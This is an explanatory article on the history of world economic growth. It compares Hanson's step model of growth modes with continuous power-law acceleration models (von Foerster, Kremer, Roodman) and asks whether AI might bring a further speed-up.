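# Foraging, farming and industry as successive accelerations of economic growth, and whether AI would be the next

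## Growth rates, doubling times and the three eras of the human economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It doubled between 2000 and 2019. In antiquity and the Middle Ages a doubling took centuries, and the earliest doublings took millennia or longer. Historians usually divide this history at the adoption of farming, which began roughly twelve thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. The world economy eventually grew much faster after each. Since about 2000, a small number of economists and forecasters have asked whether these accelerations follow a pattern, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) might bring the next one.

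The eras differ in the work people did and in what limited their output. Foragers hunted, fished and gathered food that grew without their help. Extra effort did little for them in the long run, since a band that hunted harder ran out of game sooner and had to move on. Farmers cleared, sowed and weeded land and herded animals, so the same ground fed many times more people, with some grain left over for smiths, scribes and soldiers. The supply of good land and the muscle power of people and animals limited how much they could produce. Industrial workers run, build and repair machines powered by coal, oil or electricity, and people can make more of these machines, which they can't do with land.

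The dates when farming and industry became dominant are partly a matter of convention. Farming arose separately in several regions from about 10,000 BCE and took thousands of years to displace foraging, but by 1 CE it fed most of the people alive. Industry took hold in Britain by the early nineteenth century, then in western Europe and North America, and in much of Asia only after 1950. In 1950, most of the world's workers still farmed.

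### The record in figures

The series used most here comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. He drew mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's population atlas and the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

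| Year | Population (millions) | GWP per head | GWP (billions) | Doubling time at the average pace since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | 15,000 years |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 950 years |
| 1000 CE | 265 | $453 | $120 | 1,600 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 310 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 46 years |
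| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 18 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 19 years |
| 2025 | – | – | about $88,000 | 24 years |

The doubling times are simple arithmetic on the GWP column. The last row carries Roodman's 2019 figure forward with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), much as he himself carried Maddison's figures past 2010. The rates for 2020 to 2024 are those in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). For 2025 the row uses the IMF's later figure of 3.5%, which appears in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF rates describe output and not head count, hence the two blanks. (The IMF also values 2025 world output at about $118 trillion. That figure is in current dollars at market exchange rates, and so isn't comparable with the column above.)

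Doubling times fell from about 15,000 years to 18, but not smoothly. Growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five millennia before it, and in Roodman's data GWP stayed at $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE. The last two rows also show growth slowing, so acceleration has not been constant throughout history. The IMF's October forecast was for 3.1% growth in 2026, which would keep the doubling time at about 23 years.

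The oldest entries are educated guesses, which become more speculative further back. Roodman's entries for 25,000 and 10,000 BCE imply a doubling time of nearly 60,000 years. He mostly prefers to begin at 10,000 BCE, partly because he thinks the evolution of language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed the nature of the growth process. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a companion essay for general readers, he argues that before language, a better hand-axe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

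### Exponential growth and power-law acceleration

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. The doubling time is the number of years it takes to double if that rate holds. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so something growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and something growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so that every doubling takes equally long. For example, by Roodman's figures, output per head in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7% a year, which means it has doubled about every 41 years. Exponential growth can also be slow, although people often use the word loosely for anything that shoots upwards. An economy growing exponentially at 0.1% a year would look flat for generations.

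Under power-law acceleration the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (size)^B

Here s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is zero, size does not affect the growth rate, and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last. If B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, and growth is called hyperbolic.

Suppose three economies all start at size 100 and grow at 1% a year to begin with.

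- With B = 0, the economy takes about 70 years to reach 200, another 70 to reach 400, and another 70 to reach 800.
- With B = 0.5, the same doublings take about 59, 41 and 29 years.
- With B = 1, they take 50, 25 and 12.5 years.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. When B is positive, the intervals shrink, and infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. This time is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, with 1% written as 0.01. At 1% growth, it is 100 years for B = 1 and 200 years for B = 0.5. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is called its finite-time singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must stop applying before that date, but it may still describe earlier years well.

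This is awkward for historians because the curves look so alike early on. After 50 years the three economies stand at about 165, 178 and 200. Nobody could tell them apart using ancient data, where errors of that size are not unusual. After 95 years they stand at roughly 260, 360 and 2,000.

Exponential growth also requires no interaction between people, whereas a scale effect does. Roodman credits this point to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who made it in 1960. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, together they grow by 1% a year, even if they have no contact. With a scale effect, people copy each other's inventions, which speeds growth up as numbers rise, and compete for the same fields, which slows it down. A positive B implies that, over the long run, copying has had the larger effect.

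A single exponential curve does not fit the whole record. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts examined a different GWP series, by the economist Bradford DeLong, and found growth rates spanning five orders of magnitude. Under exponential growth, an economy twice as large adds twice as much output each year. In DeLong's series it adds about 2.8 to 3.4 times as much, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. This is limited evidence for a smooth power law, because a series of exponential stages, each faster than the one before, would also show growth rates rising with size, and a line fitted across all the stages would yield a positive B. Distinguishing the two patterns requires a closer look at what happened around the transitions.

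### Why population stands in for output

Nobody measured economic output in 3000 BCE, and for most of the record scholars have only rough population figures, drawn from sources such as ancient censuses and estimates of how many people a given kind of agriculture could feed. Using population as a proxy for output depends on an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

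In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs extra output, so income per person stays near subsistence. If a village gets a better plough, food per head rises, fewer children die, and couples may marry earlier. After a few generations, more villagers are working the same land, each additional worker adds less than the last, and food per head is back about where it started. The process also runs in reverse. Roodman notes that average incomes in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, which left the survivors with more land each.

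The algebra is short. In the simplest version of the population equation in Roodman's model, population gains people in proportion to total output Y and loses them in proportion to its own size P:

yearly change in population = b × Y − d × P

Population stops changing when b × Y = d × P, which means output per head, Y/P, equals d/b. Better technology raises the population at which this balance holds but not the income per head, which depends only on the death rate, d, and on how readily food turns into surviving children, b. As long as technology improves slowly compared with how fast population can grow, income per head stays near d/b, and total output is population times a near-constant. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used this shortcut to reduce a model of population and output to one of population alone, which he could test on population estimates reaching back a million years.

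The table fits the argument well. GWP doubled almost nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820. Population growth accounts for eight of those doublings, and the rise in income from $400 to $712 a head accounts for less than one. But the flatness of income is partly an assumption. Roodman set income at $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. To fill the gaps between Maddison's estimates before 1500, he let income move with population. These numbers are therefore weak evidence that early farmers lived near subsistence.

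After 1820, population growth is no longer a good proxy for economic growth. Gross world product doubled between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019, and more than half of that growth came from higher income per head. In most of the world, women now have fewer children as living standards rise, the opposite of what Malthus's mechanism requires. A theory in which growth depends on the number of people may therefore describe the farming era accurately but explain little about an economy where extra output no longer leads to more people.

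### How two inputs combine

The villagers ran into diminishing returns because they had more hands and the same fields. The general form of that problem, what happens to output when one input multiplies and another doesn't, comes up again with machines and human labour. Economists often handle it with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form. For machines K and labour L it is

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

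where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (rho) governs how easily one input can replace the other. The more usual way to report it is as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when labour becomes 1% dearer relative to machines, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by about 2%.

How much extra machines raise output depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose a is one half and there is one unit of each input, so that output is also 1, and then the number of machines grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30. If σ is 1, it rises to 10; this is the Cobb–Douglas case, where the formula reduces to K^a × L^(1−a), which Roodman uses in his own model with several inputs. If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.98, and no number of machines could raise it above 2. When σ is low, the scarcest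 input limits output, and adding more of the other does little to raise it.

Both the case for a large AI-driven acceleration and the main case against it depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI systems and robots can do everything that workers do, machines substitute easily for people, and a roughly fixed human population need not hold output back. If some necessary tasks still require people, σ between those tasks and the automated ones may well be below 1, and the slow tasks would limit the growth of total output.

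### Three readings of the record

People who accept roughly the same growth figures still disagree about the pattern behind them. On the step reading, which the economist Robin Hanson modelled in 2000, the economy has passed through a few growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate, with transitions that were short by comparison. On the continuous reading, one power-law acceleration runs through the whole record, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from it. On the separate-causes reading, farming and industry each sped up growth for their own reasons, and no common law connects them. These readings differ over whether past accelerations are in themselves a reason to expect another from AI, or whether the case for one has to rest entirely on evidence about AI.

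## The view that growth rises in steps

Economists usually describe growth within a single period, such as the last half-century, as exponential. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a few such periods in sequence could describe growth over all of human history. He found three, which he called growth modes and named hunting, farming and industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. If a fourth mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the world economy will double in weeks.

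Hanson revised the paper repeatedly up to December 2000, and his forecast changed along the way. The data, fits and doubling times below come from his May 2000 web version.

### How exponentials add up to a step

In a simple model, an economy has two independent sectors. The old one produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 1,000 years. The new one produces one unit a year and doubles every 100 years. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so the new sector has little effect at first. Over the first 500 years, total growth rises only from 0.07% to 0.08% a year. The new sector reaches a tenth of output after about 750 years, half after 1,100 and nine tenths after 1,460, when the economy is growing at more than 0.6% a year. Going from a tenth to nine tenths takes about 700 years, less time than the old sector takes to double.

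In Hanson's model, each sector grows at a constant rate, so the economy's overall growth rate rises only while a faster-growing sector is displacing a slower one. Under a power law, by contrast, the growth rate rises whenever the economy gets larger.

### Two fits to two million years of output

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output, not just population, over so long a span. Hanson took most of his numbers from DeLong's series, but he replaced its entries before 10,000 BCE, which rested on speculations one author published in 1960. His two replacements, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE, drew on newer work, including genetic evidence. That left 54 data points, with output expressed as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

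He then looked for the curves that came closest to the logarithms of those points. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%. A version with three exponentials, combined through a CES formula instead of a plain sum, had an average error of 1.7%. His best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% on average, and it reached infinity in 2004. (These are distances from the estimates, not from what people actually produced.)

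| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Began to dominate | Doubling time, CES version | Began to dominate | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

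The unnamed mode is a problem for the four-exponential fit because Hanson could not say what way of life it represented. He thought the fit needed it only because growth had risen more slowly after 1700 than a simple sum of exponentials allows. A sum of three exponentials fitted visibly worse, so he kept three modes but loosened the assumption that they simply add up.

### Why farming arrived sharply and industry gradually

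In the CES version, an old mode of size x and a new mode of size y together produce

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is the formula for machines and labour from the previous section, without the weights and with a in place of ρ. Hanson calls a the transition power. At a = 1 the formula is a plain sum. Above 1, the two modes interfere with each other. At farming's value of 2.4, two modes of equal size together produce only a third more than either would alone, instead of twice as much. Hanson finds this sensible, since hunters and farmers competed for the same land and workers. Below 1, each mode makes the other more productive. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial technology.

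The transition power also determines how long the transition takes. The growth rate is again a weighted average of the two modes' rates, but the new mode's weight is now y^a / (x^a + y^a). For that weight to rise from 10% to 90%, y^a has to grow 81-fold relative to x^a, which is 6.3 doublings. So y needs 6.3/a doublings relative to x.

For farming this comes to 2.6 doublings, or about 2,400 years, and for industry 67 doublings, or about 430 years. The industrial transition was much shorter in years but slower relative to the pace of the economy it replaced, which is the right comparison. Farming took over within about 1% of the forager economy's doubling time, whereas industry took nearly half of the farming economy's doubling time.

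Seen close up, then, the industrial step is a long slope. Hanson's parameters imply that world output was doubling every 540 years in 1500, every 62 years in 1800, every 27 in 1900 and every 14 in 2000. The midpoint falls in 2020, and the full speed of 6.3 years lies well beyond it. (Growth since 2000 has been slower than this curve requires.)

A midpoint in 2020 does not fit the labels easily, because farming had long since shrunk to a small part of the economy in rich countries. Hanson concedes that much non-farm work would have to count as part of the "old" mode. He looked for something that had grown at the new speed before the economy did, and science was the best candidate he found. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He suggests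 that the real novelty was perhaps the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, though he says that the coincidence supports this only weakly.

### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will be drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In the CES version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so growth sped up 246 times at the first transition and 144 times at the second. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He adds a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, so hunting was about 150 times faster than that, which gives 2.1 weeks. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast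 growth rate".

The forecast is less precise in the four-exponential version. The current doubling time is 15 years, and the past speed-ups, again including brains, are roughly 150, 270, 15 and 4. Dividing 15 by each gives a next doubling time of about 0.1, 0.05, 1 or 4 years. The 1-year and 4-year forecasts depend on the unnamed 58-year mode. If that mode is part of a single industrial transition, the speed-up from 860 years to 15 is 57-fold, and the next doubling time would be about three months. The two equations fit the data almost equally well, but their forecasts range from nine days to four years.

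The published forecasts drifted accordingly. In June 1998, Hanson's announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 paper, Hanson (2000), he wrote that the evidence only "weakly" suggests a doubling time "measured in days, not years". In 2008 he restated the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he has growth speeding up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The shorter range makes more sense if he started from the six-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* distinguishes the two, describing a 15-year doubling time as about 60 times faster than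 farming and a six-year one as about 150 times faster.

The date when the industrial mode will end is even harder to estimate. If it lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, the CES version has it ending in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if the earlier mode is the era of brain growth. A slightly different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The four-exponential version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Three of these ten dates had already passed when Hanson wrote.

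In one check on the method, Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900 and calculated how much output would grow by 2000. The four-exponential fit gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES fit, which he preferred, gave 22, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than the timing of transitions.

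By 1900, though, the industrial transition was well under way, and the question is whether the method can predict a mode that hasn't started. A forecaster in 1700 with only Hanson's figures for hunting and farming would know of one speed-up, 246-fold, which implies a next doubling time of 3.7 years. If farming lasted for as many doublings as hunting did, the new mode would take over around 3200 CE. The fastest half-century on record, from 1950 to 2000, had a doubling time of 18 years, so the forecaster would have been wrong by a factor of five on speed and by more than a thousand years on the date. Someone who expected farming-era growth to continue would have been wrong by a factor of fifty on speed. The comparison counts in Hanson's favour, although it is a single trial.

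### What could cause a step

The simplest explanation Hanson found in the existing literature for why faster growth did not begin earlier is that a new mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. A village of fifty, for example, has too few customers to support a full-time toolmaker, however ingenious its people are. In a looser variant, the number of chances to stumble on a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. Under either explanation, transitions should come at roughly predictable levels of output, which would explain why each mode multiplied output by a broadly similar factor.

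Hanson's other account starts from the small, fast-growing sector in the two-sector example. Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down as the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so much that everything else starts to grow at its pace. Farming fits this description well. Populations living on domesticated plants and animals grew exponentially for several thousand years before they visibly changed the world total.

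Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the continuous reading, accepts this account for farming. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a long review of the pre-modern evidence, he treats total food as the sum of what people find and what they make, so growth can jump when the second overtakes the first. He thinks nobody has an equally convincing account for industry, and that historians offer far too many explanations. If a dozen causes contributed at different times, their combined effect would rise smoothly.

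Neither account is in Hanson's equations. In a sum of exponentials, every mode is present from the start, only very small. Roodman points out that this implies the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, which is absurd if taken literally. Going back in time, the farming term halves every 860 years, so it shrinks to a single person around 24,000 BCE. By two million BCE it is a fraction of a person with nearly 700 zeros after the decimal point. Something must have started farming at a definite time, but the equations describe only how a new mode takes over once it exists, not how it begins.

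It is also unclear why the growth rate should be constant within a mode. Hanson's 2008 article describes two opposing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. The second force is the same scale effect that the continuous reading relies on. For growth to stay exponential over thousands of years of farming, the two forces would have to balance almost exactly, and Hanson gives no reason why they should.

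Growth could also rise in steps without being exponential within each era. Garfinkel mentions a common narrative in which growth slows during each era until a breakthrough lets it surge. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds something like this in productivity, meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital. He argues that productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its percentage growth rate falls over time, and that the amounts became larger after breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, growth has changed pace abruptly, but Hanson's modes and the ratios between them are the wrong way to describe those changes.

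### How much weight two transitions can bear

The forecast's most obvious weakness is that it rests on only two past transitions between modes of human production. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern.

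Hanson assumes that speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution is also bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the two past speed-ups, 246-fold and 144-fold, give a standard 95% prediction interval for the next one that runs from a fall in the growth rate to about half its current level to a nearly 70,000-fold increase. The next doubling time could then be anything from twelve years to under an hour. The interval is this wide even though the two past ratios are close together, because two numbers can easily be close by chance.

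Adding the brain-size ratio of about 150 greatly narrows the interval, to speed-ups between 40 and 760 times, or doubling times between two months and three days. Much of the forecast's apparent precision therefore depends on whether brain growth belongs in the series. Hanson says that it isn't directly comparable, because the size of the largest animal brain is not obviously a measure of output. He includes it because human economies could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain. That is a fair reason to think brain growth led to human economies, but it does little to show that the change from evolving brains to hunting bands was the same kind of event as the change from farms to factories.

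The figure of 246 is uncertain because Hanson's series has only two data points before 10,000 BCE. The doubling time of the hunting era therefore depends on very rough estimates of the population at those two dates.

Christiano's main complaint is that the step models are too flexible for a direct comparison of fit. A sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each term. The CES version also has eight: three sizes, three rates and two transition powers. A hyperbola has two, and a power law with any exponent has three. A curve with eight adjustable numbers will nearly always pass closer to the data than one with two or three, even when the simpler one is true, so comparing 1.8% with 10% is unfair. Christiano puts this in terms of prior probability. Even someone who initially finds the two kinds of model equally plausible has to spread their belief in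 the flexible one over every possible setting of its eight numbers. Any particular setting therefore starts out very improbable, and has to fit the data much better than the simpler model to become as probable.

Roodman raised a related worry in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. Hanson never specified how errors arise, and without that there is no rigorous way to say that one curve fits better than another. If errors are independent, a run of misses in the same direction counts heavily against a model. But Hanson reports that his main errors were swings lasting some 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring points tend to go in the same direction, and his 54 points provide far fewer than 54 independent pieces of evidence.

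Defenders of steps have two decent replies. The first is that curve-fitting isn't the only evidence. Another participant in the same discussion found the penalty for extra parameters only mildly compelling, because he could name specific causes for the big shifts, whereas accounts of smooth acceleration seemed vague to him. The second reply comes from Roodman's own results. When he fitted his continuous model to data up to 1700, it implied only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. He had hoped to show that the industrial revolution could be explained as noise around a smooth trend, but he concluded that, within his model, it could not. One in ten is weak evidence by the usual standards, but he now finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

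Hanson has tried to test his model against prehistory in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says the model implies that the forager era was one long mode, with no separate revolution 50,000 years ago of the kind that Roodman associates with language. He cites finds that point to gradual change, including evidence of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. The finds count against a sudden leap in human abilities, but the continuous reading also predicts a gradual build-up, so they don't favor either reading. In the same post, Hanson treats the move from foraging to farming as about as smooth as the move from farming to industry, with growth quickening from around 100,000 years ago. His own fit, with transition powers of 2.4 and 0.094, had made one transition sharp and the other gradual.

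### A series of steps also ends at a finite date

A model built from a fixed number of exponential growth modes avoids the infinities of a power law, because no exponential ever reaches infinity. Roodman observes that such a model no longer avoids them if new modes keep coming.

Suppose that every mode lasts for eight doublings and that each is 150 times faster than the last, which is roughly Hanson's pattern. If the next mode doubles every two weeks, it lasts 16 weeks. The one after that doubles every 2.2 hours and is over in 18 hours. Its successor doubles every 54 seconds and lasts seven minutes. The durations form a geometric series, and infinitely many of them fit into less than 17 weeks. In general, if the next mode has doubling time T, each mode lasts n doublings and each is r times faster than the one before, the whole cascade takes

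n × T × r / (r − 1)

which is finite for any r above 1.

The same pattern can be expressed as a scale effect. In Hanson's CES version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, after which the growth rate doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, after which the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. The growth rate therefore rose roughly as output to the power 0.89 across the first transition and 0.95 across the second. Over the long run, Hanson's steps approximate a power law with B just over 0.9, which is nearly hyperbolic. The step and power-law readings agree on the long-run slope, but differ on what happens between transitions and how much warning there would be of the next one.

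This is why Roodman doubts that evidence for steps should make anyone less open to an explosion in growth. Karnofsky reaches a similar view for a different reason. He had argued that people should not treat the steady growth of the past two centuries as normal, and he thinks a record of distinct growth modes supports that argument nearly as well as continuous acceleration does.

Hanson announced the March 2000 revision under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and wrote that he was basically predicting a singularity within the next century. But he thought it might well be unreasonable to expect an infinite series of ever-faster modes, and asked only whether a world that had already changed modes several times might do so once more. Even a slow new mode, with a doubling time of two years, would double output twenty times in forty years, multiplying it about a million times. He thought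 growth would very likely run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

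## The view that growth accelerates continuously

A power law can describe the history of economic growth without dividing it into separate growth modes. On this view, farming and steam engines were two unusually useful products of a process that was under way long before either. The case for it is that the curve fits the historical estimates closely with very few adjustable parameters, and that there is a mechanism that would produce such a curve.

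### An equation for people who communicate

Biologists in 1960 described population growth in two standard ways. If food is unlimited and nothing interferes, the population grows exponentially. If food or space is limited, crowding slows growth and numbers level off. The second description works well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be different because they communicate. Flies in a bottle can only compete. People can teach each other and divide up work, and a large enough coalition resembles, in the language of game theory, a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger coalition should be a stronger player. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people. With s and B as before,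 their equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is population and dy/dt is the number of people it gains in a year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B.

To solve the equation, let x = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Then x changes by −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt a year, and substituting for dy/dt leaves −s × B, a constant. So x falls in a straight line and hits zero on a definite date, t_c. Turning x back into y gives

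y = [s × B × (t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Population depends only on the time left until t_c, and it is infinite when no time is left.

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best value of B was about 1.01, so growth was almost exactly hyperbolic, and the typical error was 7%. When B is 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left, and each doubling uses up half of that time. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the article's title named the day as Friday, 13 November. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke. (World population left the curve soon after 1960. It was 7.6 billion in 2019, when the formula gives more than 20 billion.)

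Von Foerster and colleagues used the date to argue for population control, with families of just over two children. They thought that technology would keep feeding people, as it had for a hundred generations, and that humanity would run out of room before it ran out of food.

They also claimed that, with the population estimates available at the time, Charlemagne could have used the curve to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors shrank mostly because less time was left. The error was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and an eighth for Napoleon. The 7% error also depends on the choice of population estimates. For 1 CE, the formula gives 95 million people, whereas Roodman's series has 168 million.

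Roodman plots gross world product (GWP) against the time left until 2047, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law is a straight line on such a chart, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples along it. But the chart gives the last few decades as much room as several millennia of prehistory, which flattens a lot of detail. The ecologist Edward Deevey published a similar chart of population in 1960. It also rises in a roughly straight line overall, but with a wave each for toolmaking, farming and industry, so it could be used to support either steps or continuous acceleration.

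### More people, more ideas

The coalition argument was only a sketch. Economists developed a more specific account, in which people share ideas. A plough can work only one field at a time, but every farmer can use its design at once without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. In a passage that Roodman quotes, the economist Paul Romer gives the example of iron oxide. A century earlier, its only visual use was as a pigment. By 1990, people had better instructions for using the same material and were coating plastic tape with it to record films.

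The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. If a population twice as large makes twice as many discoveries, each person has twice as many to use, because one person's use of a discovery doesn't leave less for others. In a Malthusian economy, better techniques then support more people, who make more discoveries.

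The simplest version of this loop takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. (It's below 1 because the amount of land is fixed.)

- Income per head, A × P^(α−1), stays at subsistence, so technology must grow at (1 − α) times the growth rate of population.
- Each person has a certain chance of improving technology by a certain percentage, so technology grows at a rate of g × P, where g measures inventiveness.
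- Population therefore grows at g × P / (1 − α), which is proportional to its own size.

This is hyperbolic growth, with B = 1. If α is one half, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people.

B is lower if good ideas become harder to find. For example, if doubling the level of technology doubles the inventive effort needed for each further percentage improvement, and α is one half, B falls from 1 to 0.5. Growth still accelerates, because the number of inventors rises faster than the difficulty of inventing.

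The loop assumes that births can keep up with the number of people the Earth can support. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, models a version in which technology raises that number and the actual population follows closely. Once it rises faster than people can reproduce, population can grow only exponentially, at its maximum biological rate. So the mechanism behind von Foerster's curve, taken literally, keeps population finite.

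Acceleration doesn't have to end in a singularity even without this limit. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology drive each other, but growth rates depend on the logarithms of their levels. In a one-variable version, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If growth starts at 1% a year and gains half a percentage point with each doubling, successive doublings take about 70, 47, 35 and 28 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit in a finite time. Michael Kremer's later version returned to a power law, which produces a singularity at a finite date.

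### The loop without Malthus

In most of the world, extra output no longer leads to extra people, but it can still pay for machines, education and research. Roodman argues that this is enough to keep the loop going. In his example, an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, the economy can add four units to each input. This triples each input from 2 to 6, so output grows ninefold to 36. After one more generation, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

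The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, settles into steady growth because it treats technology and labour as growing at fixed rates, for reasons the model does not cover. Roodman points out that this steadiness is an assumption. If every input depends on output, output in this family of models almost never grows steadily and usually either takes off or decays. The economist Charles Jones has suggested population growth as a natural source of steady growth. But in the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per head stayed roughly constant.

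This is the best theoretical argument for the continuous reading, since it makes acceleration the normal case and steady growth what needs explaining. It also holds even if research yields fall substantially as technology advances. In Roodman's illustrative economy, the tendency to take off disappears only if each 1% advance in technology cuts the yield of research spending by more than 9%. He puts the actual figure for the United States between 1930 and 2015 at about 3%. However, these results come from a Cobb–Douglas production function. If the elasticity of substitution is lower, one scarce input could hold back growth. The theory also struggles to explain two centuries of steady growth in output per head.

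### Kremer's two tests

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the theory on estimates of world population over a million years. He took the earliest figures from Deevey, those from 10,000 BCE to 1900 mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and nearly all the later ones from United Nations yearbooks. For each interval between estimates, he calculated the average yearly growth rate and tested how well the population at the start of the interval explained it. This is a harder test than drawing a curve through all the points, because each interval has to fit separately.

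The simple theory implies a B of 1. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated 1.22 from data up to 1960, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.112, and another of his regressions gave 1.03. Both estimates are far from the 0 that exponential growth requires. The first is about two standard errors above 1, so up to 1960 population may have accelerated even faster than the hyperbola the simple theory implies.

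Kremer's other test compares isolated societies, so it doesn't require fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the land links between Asia and the Americas, and between Australia and Tasmania. For roughly ten thousand years, people on either side could not copy each other's inventions. If larger populations have more ideas, the societies that began with more people should have had faster technological change and population growth. Kremer found that they did. In a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, he adds that they also reached higher population densities.

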